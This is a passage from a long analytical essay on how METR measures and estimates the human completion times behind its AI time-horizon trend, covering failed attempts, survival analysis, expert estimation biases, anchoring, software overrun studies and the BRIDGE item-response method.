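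METR therefore needs several attempts at each task to get precise human times, because much of the variation would remain even if it recruited people of similar ability. If single times scatter by a factor of two, as in the example above, the geometric mean of three attempts is still typically off by a factor of about 1.5. These errors differ from task to task, so they partly cancel over a suite. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the spread in their baselines, and this barely changed the trend. An error that all the participants share, for instance because METR paid them all in the same way, does not cancel.

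### Turning several attempts into one time

Suppose three people complete a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up after 10 hours. The task's length depends on what one does with these four numbers:

| Rule | Human time |
|---|---|
| Fastest success | 2.0 hours |
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 4.0 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 4.7 hours |
| Geometric mean, with the failure entered as 10 hours | 5.0 hours |
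| Survival analysis, if times scatter by a factor of two | 5.5 hours |
| Slowest success | 8.0 hours |

METR chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly lognormal and because it predicts agents' success better than the arithmetic mean. According to METR, the arithmetic mean would make the averages about 25% higher. The arithmetic mean is the right one for a budget. A company that pays people like the three who succeeded to do the example task a hundred times should expect a bill for about 470 hours. A manager who uses METR's human times as expected costs will therefore set aside too little, even if each time is accurate.

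Failed attempts are a harder problem because there are so many of them. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. On the longer tasks, they often failed more than half the time.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only the successes. First, they would need far more baselines to work out how people's chance of success on each task grows with the time they spend. Second, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent. Some lacked the right expertise, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early, so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

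But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. The fourth person in the example worked ten hours, longer than the others, and METR's rule excludes that time. Kwa and colleagues accept that the human times for their longer tasks are probably too low for this reason. If so, METR has underestimated both the agents' horizons and how fast those horizons are growing, because the error is largest for the tasks that only the newest agents can do.

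Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for this kind of incomplete record. Medical researchers developed much of it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients will live longer than the study lasted. Similarly, the failed attempt shows that the fourth person needed more than 10 hours.

To use this information, a statistician assumes a shape for the distribution of times, here a lognormal one, and finds the typical time that best fits all four attempts. The fit depends on how likely a time of exactly the observed length would be for each success, and how likely a time of more than 10 hours would be for the failure. A typical time of 4 hours fits the successes well but makes the failure unlikely, since only about one person in eleven would need more than 10 hours. The best fit is about 5.5 hours. That is higher than the 5.0 hours from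 entering the failure as 10, because the fourth person would have taken more than 10 hours to finish.

If the fourth person had given up after one hour, the estimate would have been 4.05 hours, almost the same as leaving that attempt out. Nearly everyone needs more than an hour for this task, so an attempt abandoned that early provides very little information about how long the task takes. Recording it as a one-hour completion would wrongly lower the geometric mean to 2.8 hours.

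Survival analysis usually assumes that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. That is true of someone who stops because the working day is over, but not of someone who stops after realising that the task is beyond them and who may never have finished it. In that case, the method still underestimates the time needed. It overestimates the time when people leave tasks they could soon have finished for others that pay better. METR would need to know why each person stopped before it could decide whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

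### What uncertain human times do to the trend

Lacking the raw data, the independent reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treated every human time as exact, as METR does. It warned that the resulting ranges were too narrow and that this "could be a big deal".

When ErnestScribbler dropped this assumption in November 2026, the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. The intervals were already wide because the suite has few tasks. Independent errors combine through their squares, so even a 14% increase requires a new error more than half as large as all the existing ones together. The human times are therefore quite uncertain, but the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty.

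Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If horizons double every four months, agents reached any given horizon six to ten weeks earlier than METR's figures imply. A systematic error, such as if METR had happened to recruit only unusually fast or only unusually slow professionals, would shift the horizons 2.3-fold, which equals almost five months of progress at the same rate.

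In a near-term forecast, errors in the human times can matter more than errors in the doubling time, which moved by less than 10%. Going from a 16-hour horizon to one of 167 hours takes about three and a half doublings, or 13 to 14 months at four months each. A 10% error in the doubling time changes that by less than a month and a half, while an error of a factor of 2.3 in all the human times changes it by nearly five months. Errors in the doubling time become the larger problem only when the forecast goes much further ahead.

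Stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, since METR tries to match people with tasks that suit them. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. Suppose average professionals do the one-hour tasks, and people twice as fast do the 16-hour tasks. An average professional would then need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. If the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, it appears to double every four months. In the hours of an average professional, it has risen from 1 to 32, doubling every 3.2 months.

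Counting only successes has the same effect even if METR assigns people to tasks at random. Almost everyone can finish an easy task, so its human time reflects the whole group, while the time for a task that most people fail reflects only the strongest people.

METR has argued that an error of this kind would hardly affect its long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That is more than 13 doublings, and a twofold error that builds up gradually over that range adds or removes only one. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one of the recent trend, which covers far fewer doublings and depends on the longest tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that errors in the estimated lengths of those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

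### People who know the code

Unlike METR's participants, most programmers work on software they already know. Kwa and colleagues measured what that knowledge is worth on a few real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers, who look after that code, had already fixed the problems and recorded how long it took. METR then gave some of the same problems to its contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer scored each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means the change was ready to go into the code:

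| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that fails because a folder is missing | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Reweight the data in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Second part of a two-part problem (contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

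The contractor who worked on the statistical procedure hadn't really finished, since a score of 0.25 means the change still needed corrections. The true gap on that problem is therefore larger than the table shows.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also attempted these problems. The contractors' times roughly predicted their success rates, but the maintainers' times predicted them poorly. Adding the comments took a maintainer under five minutes, but the models never completed it properly in about 30 attempts. However, contractors often didn't know the tools and had to look up, for example, what bootstrapping was, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

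This comparison matters to employers who want to predict when agents will be able to do a month of their own staff's work. If experienced staff are always 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, a month of their work equals 5 to 18 months of human time as METR measures it. If the time horizon doubles every four months, agents would be able to do that work 9 to 17 months after they reach METR's one-month horizon.

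But the ratio may not be constant. On all four problems, the contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code, and an extra hour and a half would hardly matter on a month-long project. Because a bigger job involves more of the code and more of the reasons behind earlier decisions, which may not be written down, the extra time probably grows with the job, but less than proportionally. Four small problems are not enough to confirm this, and METR has published no similar comparison for tasks of a day or a week.

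METR chooses tasks for its suite that need little background knowledge. This makes the measurements more consistent, but the suite therefore provides little evidence about the work that depends most on such knowledge.

### Should people be scored like agents?

METR counts an agent's failed attempts but discards a person's. Kwa and colleagues also fitted the kind of success curve used for agents to the participants' attempts, including the failed ones. In the same notation, the curve has α = 2.55 and β = 0.39, with time in minutes, which gives the participants a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. By this standard, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in early 2025.

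Some critics conclude that METR's usual 50% standard is unfair to agents. If the participants' curve continues in a straight line, people would succeed on only about 7% of tasks that take 167 hours. There would be no obvious reason to demand 50% from an agent before calling it as good as a person. One proposal is to report the length of task up to which an agent succeeds more often than people do. This is the point where the two curves cross:

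t = 2^((α_agent − α_people)/(β_agent − β_people))

For GPT-5, α is about 4.1 and β about 0.58, so the crossing is at roughly four and a half hours, about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 was more reliable than the participants on shorter tasks, but its success rate fell faster as tasks became longer.

METR replies that the participants' horizon is artificially low. They could earn money for up to eight hours on each task, so one would expect a horizon of around eight hours if they used all that time. Many instead gave up early, which the payment scheme encouraged. Their curve therefore reflects their pay and patience as well as their ability. An employee who is stuck has stronger reasons to keep going and can usually ask a colleague for help.

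The proposed measure is also too sensitive to the human data to be of much use for forecasting. Claude Opus 4.5's slope is close to the participants' slope, so the formula's denominator is close to zero and the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The participants' curve implies that they succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. If a different pay scheme motivated people better and raised this to 50%, the crossing would fall to 36 minutes.

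METR is right not to treat its participants' success rate as the limit of what professionals can do. The critics are also right that a 50% horizon doesn't show whether an agent is as reliable as a person, since nobody knows how often well-motivated professionals would succeed on the same long tasks. METR could find out by giving people more time, paying them enough to persist and recording why they stop. It could also use those records to decide how to count failed attempts when calculating human times.

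## Asking experts how long a task would take

METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the human completion times for 26 of them are estimates rather than measurements. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, written by a person who supplied one of the test tasks, explains that METR mostly stopped people after eight hours. Under that rule, nobody can be timed finishing a week-long task, so its length has to be estimated.

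Some shorter tasks have estimated times too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks, compared with about 12% in the original suite. It does so when it has no usable measurements, for instance because too few people completed the task or, as ErnestScribbler notes, because nobody did. METR therefore has to estimate times for many of the tasks its own professionals struggled with most, and these may also be the hardest to estimate.

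The measured horizons of the newest models depend heavily on these estimates. Cotra counted 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A model this strong fails few of the shorter tasks, so its horizon would change a great deal if those 19 tasks took people 20 hours rather than 10. Most of the human times in the longer suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 are also estimates.

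For the January 2026 suite, METR also changed its estimates of how long 13 tasks take humans, without changing the tasks' definitions. Other fields often have even less data on how long tasks take. When METR compared horizons across domains, people had attempted every task in some benchmarks, but other benchmarks had only rough annotations or a timed sample, and some had only estimated durations.

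### How far software projects overrun

Finished software projects give a first idea of how far off expert estimates are likely to be. In the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 60 to 80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and average overruns were 30 to 40%.

The Standish Group, an American consultancy, had published a much larger figure in its 1994 CHAOS report, an average cost overrun of 189%. Researchers and government advisers repeated it for years. Jørgensen and Moløkken (by then Moløkken-Østvold) examined it in 2006 and concluded that it was probably much too high. The company had asked IT executives to share stories of failure, so its sample probably contained too many troubled projects. It also didn't make clear whether projects had cost 189% more than planned or 189% of the plan, an overrun of 89%, and it didn't explain how it had treated projects that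 cost less than planned.

Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef (2010) also rejected the CHAOS report's success rates. The Standish Group called a project successful only if it delivered everything on time and within budget. A company can meet that standard by inflating its estimates, while one whose estimates are too low as often as too high will fail it about half the time. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in the organisations they studied. They also argued that an average over many organisations is meaningless when some habitually estimate high and others low.

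The choice of overrun figure matters for a forecast. If the tasks with estimated lengths in METR's suite actually take 35% longer than estimated, a typical overrun, and a model's horizon depends entirely on those tasks, its true horizon is 1.35 times the measured one. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals less than two months of progress. With an overrun of 189%, it would equal about six months.

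But METR can't simply add 35% to its estimates. Customers often choose the cheapest of several bids, and the cheapest bid is likely to be based on too low an estimate, even if the bids are right on average. METR doesn't select its estimates this way, so they may be less optimistic than those in the surveys.

Other evidence suggests that the surveys make estimates look more accurate than they are. Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg (2001) found that some teams adjusted the work to fit an estimate that was too low, especially when the requirements were incomplete and keeping costs down was a priority. Projects with well-specified requirements and a high priority on quality overran. METR's tasks are more like these projects, because the scoring is fixed and nobody can drop a feature to finish on time.

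### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their work to go as planned even when they know similar work has usually run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) tested this on 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis. On average, the students predicted they would need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took about 55 days, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

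In another of their experiments, people thought aloud while making a prediction. They mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. When asked about earlier delays, people tended to blame unusual events, such as a broken computer, which they didn't expect to happen again. Each event may be unlikely to recur, but something else usually goes wrong.

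The thesis result doesn't carry over directly to human times, because the students predicted calendar time and METR needs only the hours of work. Much of the delay may have come from other courses or from not starting, and the students might have been quite accurate about the hours.

METR's experts also estimate how long someone else would take. Buehler and colleagues found that observers tended to overestimate how long another person would take to complete a task. But when Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people with different levels of experience how long beginners would need for a task with a mobile phone, the most experienced people predicted worst, because they underestimated the beginners' difficulties. Techniques meant to correct this had little effect.

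METR's professionals are experienced but new to the material. An estimator who wrote the task or has read the solution may overlook how long it takes to find out which file matters or why an obvious approach fails. An estimator who knows the task only from a description may imagine difficulties that never arise. Estimated human times could therefore be too short or too long, depending on who makes the estimate and what they know, so the literature on the planning fallacy doesn't show that they are too short.

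### Anchors, irrelevant details and inconsistency

People's estimates also move towards numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook (2005) gave 23 graduate students and software professionals the requirements for a program and asked how long it would take to develop. Some participants read a comment from a manager who admitted having no experience with estimating but guessed two months. Others read the same comment with a guess of 20 months, and a third group saw no number. The 20-month group's average estimate was more than twice the two-month group's.

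In practice the effect may be smaller. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad (2011) paid 46 outsourcing companies in various countries to estimate the same five projects. They randomly gave some companies the original specification and others an altered one. One alteration shortened the text without removing any content. Another mentioned the client's unrealistically low cost expectations. A third described how little effort the old system had taken, and a fourth required the work to fit into a short period. These changes affected the estimates much less than similar ones had in laboratory experiments. The study is probably a better guide than those experiments to how companies estimate when they have their own methods and a commercial reason to be careful. A researcher who looks at a test task for a few minutes and writes down a number may be closer to the laboratory experiments.

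Even without a misleading number, the same person's estimates for a task can vary. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced professionals estimate 60 tasks over three months, and included six of the tasks twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, as if a developer had said 10 hours one month and 17 another. The correlation between the first and second estimates was 0.7, so the developers could usually tell large tasks from small ones but were quite unsure of the actual hours.

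Like the scatter in baseline times, this inconsistency partly cancels out over many tasks, but it matters more at the long end of METR's suite, which has few tasks. An anchor is worse because it can shift many estimates in the same direction.

Eight hours is an obvious candidate for such an anchor because it is the length of a working day, METR's usual limit for a baseline, and the time METR assigns to the RE-Bench problems. If estimators start from eight hours and adjust too little, they might estimate one week for a task that would take three.

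Knowing how agents did on a task could do even more harm. Suppose an estimator learns that an agent solved a task in ten minutes and lowers the estimated human time from 20 hours to 12. Human time is supposed to predict whether agents succeed, but now it partly reflects their success. Human time and agent success will then look more strongly related than they are, and the agents' measured horizons will be too short because the tasks they solved were given shorter times.

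### Are long tasks more often underestimated?

A bias that changes with the length of the task would affect the trend as well as individual horizons. Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie (2005) reviewed psychological studies of how long people expect tasks to take, and found that people tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. They suggested that this happens because people misremember how long earlier tasks took. If people remember long tasks as shorter than they were, they can base a prediction on experience and still predict too little time.

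Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) found the same pattern in a review covering psychology experiments and software projects. If METR's experts also underestimate long tasks, the long tasks in its suite would take people longer than their recorded times.

However, part of the pattern can arise without any bias. Suppose a company's typical task takes four hours. The logarithms of its estimates and of the actual times have the same average and the same spread, with a correlation of 0.8. The company's estimates are then neither too high nor too low overall. But the result looks quite different depending on how an analyst groups the tasks:

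| Length used for grouping | Typical estimate, if that is the actual time | Typical actual time, if that is the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 40 hours | 25 hours | 25 hours |

The company seems to underestimate its long tasks if we group them by actual time, but to overestimate them if we group them by estimate. Tasks that took 40 hours had a typical estimate of 25, and tasks estimated at 40 hours typically took 25. A task is more likely to be among the longest if something went unexpectedly wrong, and more likely to have one of the highest estimates if the estimator was too cautious. In both cases, 40 hours is ten times the figure for the typical task, and 25 hours is about 6.3 (10^0.8) times that figure. The same effect let analysts of COCOMO-style data find opposite exponents in the same projects.

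Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Barbara Kitchenham (2012) showed that the relationship between project size and overrun in published research depends on how studies measure size. Studies that used actual cost found larger percentage overruns on larger projects, while those that used estimated cost found smaller overruns on larger projects, or no difference. The researchers concluded that such project records can't establish that estimation bias depends on project size. Experiments in which researchers set the task size give more convincing evidence that people overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones, because the tasks aren't sorted by how they happened to turn out.

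Even in an experiment, the pattern can come from sound judgment. An estimator who isn't sure how big a task is should stay closer to the middle of the range than one who knows. The unsure estimator will underestimate the tasks that turn out to be longest, but tasks they estimate at 40 hours will take about 40 hours on average.

METR needs to know how long people really take on the tasks that its experts rate at 40 hours, so the relevant comparison starts from the estimate. The studies that show the largest underestimation mostly started from the actual time, which answers a different question. If METR's experts are cautious in the way just described, their estimates could be right on average, but if they simply underestimate large jobs, the estimates are too low. If METR searches for long tasks and keeps those with the highest estimates, it may have picked tasks that take less time than estimated.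 The general literature gives some reason to suspect that long tasks take longer than experts expect, but it doesn't justify a particular correction.

### Estimated times for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a direct example of how estimates can change a trend in AI. It is a set of 500 programming problems from large open-source projects, such as the plotting library matplotlib. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers checked the problems and estimated how long each would take to fix. The developers chose from broad time ranges, starting with "less than 15 minutes", and put most of the problems at under an hour.

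Kwa and colleagues used these estimates to calculate horizons in the same way as for METR's own tasks. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's suite. The annotators' estimates were lower than the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest problems. This shortens the measured horizons of weak models more than those of stronger models, so progress looks faster than it was.

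This is the opposite of the usual finding that people overestimate short tasks. The likely reason is that the annotators estimated the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while the contractors had no such preparation.

If contractors needed a fixed amount of extra time to get to know the code, that would produce a distortion of about the right size. Suppose annotators rate one problem at 10 minutes and another at 2 hours, and contractors need an extra half hour on each, so they take 40 minutes and 2.5 hours. Going from the easier problem to the harder one takes 3.6 doublings on the annotators' scale but only 1.9 on the contractors'. If the best models took 250 days to make that improvement, their horizon would seem to double every 70 days with the annotators' times and every 131 days with the contractors'.

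The numbers in this example are invented, and Kwa and colleagues describe the annotators' times only as a likely cause. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways that could affect how fast models improved on them. But the example shows that estimates can cause a large error even when they are accurate for the engineer the annotators were asked to imagine. Whoever collects estimates should ask annotators to imagine someone who knows the code as well as the people who do the timed tasks.

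### Developers' estimates of their own speed

In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers could misjudge how long a task takes even after they had done it. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on.

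Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of nearly 40%.

The developers recorded how long they worked, so they only had to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR's experts make the same kind of guess when they estimate how long a person would take on a long task. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt such estimates, even when the expert has just done similar work, but it doesn't show how far off METR's experts are. The developers compared two ways of working, which may be harder than estimating the length of one task.

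Newer AI models seem to speed developers up considerably, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back some of their work, because they expected AI to make it faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the measured gain. Many developers also had several agents working on different tasks at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

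Developers in 2026 are thus right that AI saves them time, but METR's update doesn't show whether they know how much. The update also suggests that it will become harder to measure or estimate how long tasks take people without AI. If programmers avoid working without it, METR will have more trouble finding people for its baselines, and experts will have fewer recent memories of unaided work to base estimates on.

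### Ways to get better estimates

Buehler and colleagues found in experiments that students' predictions were no longer too optimistic when the students were asked to recall how long similar assignments had taken and to connect this with the assignment they were about to do. Students who recalled past assignments without making that connection were still too optimistic.

Reference-class forecasting makes this procedure more systematic. The estimator collects a group of similar finished jobs, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI (2004) did this for the British Department for Transport. From earlier rail projects, they calculated that a planner would need to add 40% to the estimated cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The planner doesn't need to know what will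 go wrong, because the earlier overruns already include the effects of whatever went wrong on those projects.

The main difficulty is finding jobs that are similar enough. A software company's timesheets may contain hundreds of week-long tasks, but the people who did them knew the code. METR would have to adjust for that familiarity, but it has compared employees with contractors on only a few short problems. It could also look for freelance jobs with recorded hours, since freelancers are often as new to the material as METR's participants.

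Asking people to reflect on their experience doesn't seem to improve their estimates. Jørgensen and Tanja Gruschke (2009) had 20 software professionals estimate and complete the same five tasks. After each task, half spent at least 30 minutes analysing how their estimate compared with the outcome, but their later estimates were no more accurate than the others'. Estimators probably need recorded figures for many tasks, not just a discussion of the last one.

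Several estimators are usually better than one if they don't influence each other at the start. If a single estimate is typically off by a factor of two and four people's errors are independent, the geometric mean of their estimates is typically off by a factor of only 1.4. But people who read the same unclear description will make some of the same errors. If shared errors account for half the variance, four estimators only reduce the factor to 1.7, and adding more can't bring it below 1.6.

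Discussion can correct a shared error that averaging leaves in place. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2004) had 20 professionals estimate a project on their own and then agree on an estimate in groups of four. The groups' estimates were higher than the average individual estimate and closer to the effort the project actually took. One possible reason is that the groups thought of more of the necessary activities. One person might remember that the old data need converting, for example, and another that someone has to write the installation guide.

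Many software teams use a version of this called planning poker. Each member privately chooses a card with an estimate, then all reveal their cards together. Those with the highest and lowest numbers explain why, and the team estimates again. Nobody hears a senior colleague's number first, so there's less risk of anchoring. Moløkken-Østvold and two colleagues (2008) introduced the method for half of the tasks in a real project. The agreed estimates were more accurate than the average of the individual estimates for the same tasks, but no more accurate than the estimates single developers made for the other half. Planning poker is therefore a sensible way to combine several opinions, but a team shouldn't expect it to make poor estimates good.

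Hiding an anchor works better than warning people about it. In an experiment by Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004), estimators learned how much effort the customer expected a project to take. The researchers told them that the customer knew nothing about the effort required, and asked for realistic estimates. The customer's number still had a large effect, though the professionals thought it had influenced them little or not at all. With almost no extra work, METR could withhold agents' results, the length the task's author had in mind and other people's estimates until an expert has committed to a number.

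None of these methods shows whether the resulting estimates are right. For that, METR has to time people on some of the long tasks and compare the results with estimates that experts made beforehand. It could then correct the remaining estimates with a formula such as

log(actual time) = a + b · log(estimate)

Here *a* corrects for estimates that are consistently too low or too high, and *b* lets the error grow or shrink with task length. Because the formula starts from the estimate, it avoids the problem of grouping tasks by how long they actually took. Suppose tasks estimated at 10 hours take 12, and tasks estimated at 40 hours take 60. The actual time then grows fivefold each time the estimate grows fourfold. If this pattern held, a task estimated at 160 hours would take 300.

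That last step is risky, because nobody would have timed a task of that length. Even the average error is hard to measure from a few tasks. If errors on single tasks vary by a factor of two, an average over five tasks is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, and one over 20 tasks by a factor of about 1.2. METR's January 2026 suite has five long tasks with measured times, which is enough to detect wildly wrong estimates but not to tell whether estimates are 20% too low.

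METR would also have to choose the timed tasks at random. If it used only tasks that people finished, the correction would suit the easier tasks and might be too small for the rest. Timing three people on each of ten week-long tasks would take about 1,200 hours, nearly half the time METR spent on all the baselines in its original study. Some people would fail or give up, so the total would be higher, but the same ten tasks could help correct the estimates for every other task of similar length.

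## Estimating task lengths with statistical and language models

A model that predicts how long tasks take people would cost far less per task than timing them and could cover thousands of tasks. Software researchers have compared such models with experts since about 1990. AI researchers have recently tried two new kinds. One infers a task's length from the set of AI systems that can solve it, and the other is a language model that reads the task and estimates its length.

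### Formal models against experts

Simple formulas predict at least as well as experts in most fields where researchers have compared them. The psychologist Paul Meehl reported this for clinical judgement in 1954, and later reviews mostly agreed. Experts seem to do relatively better in software estimation. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004) found 15 comparisons, of which five favoured experts, five favoured models and five showed no difference. Jørgensen's *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (2007) covered 16 studies, many of which were also in the 2004 review. Experts had the smaller average error in ten and models in six.

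Across the 12 studies that reported a percentage error, experts were off by an average of 99% and models by 107%, weighted by the number of estimates. Both averages fell to 78% when Jørgensen left out one laboratory study with very poor estimates. Experts were more accurate in three of the six field studies, and models in the other three.

Jørgensen's main explanation is that experts have information that isn't in the model's inputs. A project leader may know that one of the programmers solved a very similar problem last year, or that another tends to add features nobody asked for. A model with an input for every such fact would need records of far more projects than most companies have. In the studies where experts saw only the model's inputs, their average error was 157%, compared with 36% where they had more information. The two groups of studies covered different projects, so information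 may not account for the whole gap. Extra information also can't be the only reason experts did well, because they beat the models in three of the four studies that gave both the same information. The models were often poor, especially when nobody had calibrated them to the company's own projects.

Experts also differ widely in accuracy, which is lost when their results are averaged. In a 1991 experiment by Steven Vicinanza and colleagues, five experienced professionals estimated ten finished projects. The best was off by 32% on average and the worst by 1,107%, while the function-point model was off by 107% and COCOMO by 758%. A company that knew its best estimator could do without either model, but past accuracy only moderately predicts later accuracy. In a group of 20 professionals, the correlation between accuracy on earlier and later tasks was 0.40. Combining experts with models is safer,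 since in the four studies that tried it, the combined estimates were about as accurate as the better of the two methods alone.

METR's experts have less of an advantage over a model than a project leader has when estimating a commercial project. A test task has no customer, and the estimator doesn't know who will attempt it. The task description and a sample solution contain most of what anyone could know about the task's length, and a language model can read both. The reviews therefore give less reason to prefer human estimates for test tasks than for commercial projects.

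### Estimation by analogy

Vicinanza's best expert compared each project with similar ones from the past. Researchers have turned this into a formal method, which finds the most similar finished projects and adjusts their effort for size. Suppose a company wants to estimate a project of 110 function points that must exchange data with three other systems, and has three finished projects to compare it with:

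| Finished project | Function points | Linked systems | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 900 hours |
| B | 120 | 5 | 1,800 hours |
| C | 300 | 3 | 3,300 hours |

To put points and links on the same scale, the method divides each difference by that measure's range in the records, which is 200 points for size and three for links. Project A differs from the new one by 0.05 in size and 0.33 in links, so its distance is √(0.05² + 0.33²), or about 0.34. The distances for B and C are 0.67 and 0.95. A is the closest, and scaling its effort up by a tenth gives an estimate of 990 hours.

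The answer depends on choices that the records don't determine. Averaging the two closest projects, each adjusted for size, gives 1,320 hours. If links count three times as much as size, C becomes the closest project and the estimate is 1,210 hours. This may be why analogy models have had mixed results. In one of the studies Jørgensen reviewed, one analogy model was more accurate than the experts and two were less accurate. Fiona Walkerden and Ross Jeffery (1999) got the best results when people chose the similar project and a formula adjusted its effort for size.

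METR could use the same mixture for its long tasks. An expert would choose the most similar task that people have completed and then judge how much longer the new one would take. But METR has few long tasks with measured times, so the closest match to a 60-hour task may be one that took eight hours.

### Predicting story points from text

A neural network can look for similarities in the wording of tasks without anyone choosing the features. Morakot Choetkiertikul and colleagues (2019) trained one to predict story points from a work item's title and description. They used 23,313 items from 16 open-source projects, training on older items and testing on newer ones. They reported that the network was more accurate than several other methods, including always predicting the project's average or median.

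Vali Tawosi, Rebecca Moussa and Federica Sarro (2022) repeated the work with the original data and almost 32,000 more items. The network was significantly more accurate than the median rule in only 8 of 42 comparisons, and more training data did not improve it. They concluded that similar wording is not enough to determine how many points an item should get.

The median is hard to beat because story points cover a narrow range. Suppose ten items have 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8 and 13 points. Guessing the median, 3, for every item gives an average error of only 2.3 points, without reading the items. A network with an average error of 2.2 points would have learned almost nothing, even though its error sounds small. Even a perfect network would only predict the number a team chose, which may not reflect how long the work took.

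Testing a model on data later than its training data also matters. When Frank Niessink and Hans van Vliet (1997) compared estimates for 140 changes to a software system, an analogy model beat the experts, but it could use every other change in the records, including later ones, while the experts had known only about earlier work. For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to use tasks published after its training data ends. Otherwise the model may have seen the solution, or even the recorded time.

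The same two checks apply to automatic estimates of human time. On SWE-bench Verified, annotators put just over half of the problems between 15 minutes and an hour, so an estimator that always chose that range would be right about half the time.

### BRIDGE

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimate a task's length without reading the task. They start from the results of many AI systems on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (security puzzles), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations). They count each result as a success or a failure, and have results for about half of the possible pairs of system and task.

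They then fit an item-response model, in which the probability p that a system solves a task follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. When θ equals b, the system has a 50% chance of success. The fit estimates all three together, so a task doesn't look easy just because only strong systems attempted it. Liu and colleagues also tried using plain success rates, which don't account for which systems attempted each task, and got time estimates that were much too short.

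The next step converts difficulty into time. On METR's tasks, a straight line relating difficulty, b, to the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation, and each unit of b multiplies the predicted time by 2.26. If a task with b = 0 takes a person 10 minutes, one with b = 3 should take 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes. Liu and colleagues use this line to estimate times for the other benchmarks, whose tasks have no exact human times on METR's scale.

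On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the annotators' time ranges and matched them better than estimates from two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, but the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in recorded times. Both can be true if most of the tasks have similar lengths. If both figures refer to logarithms of time and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, predicting the same typical length for every task would put about 80% of predictions within a factor of two of the recorded time. Liu and colleagues did not test this baseline.

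Cybench also records human time in an unusual way, as the time the first team in a competition took to solve each puzzle. METR's human times are averages over several people, so accurate predictions on METR's scale should usually be longer than the fastest team's times. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ranked the puzzles reasonably well but gave times that were too long, and this difference in how human time is measured may explain part of their error. The test also left out every puzzle that no AI system had solved, because BRIDGE can't estimate their difficulty reliably. BRIDGE is therefore least useful for tasks just beyond the abilities of the best agents, which are the ones forecasters most need to measure.

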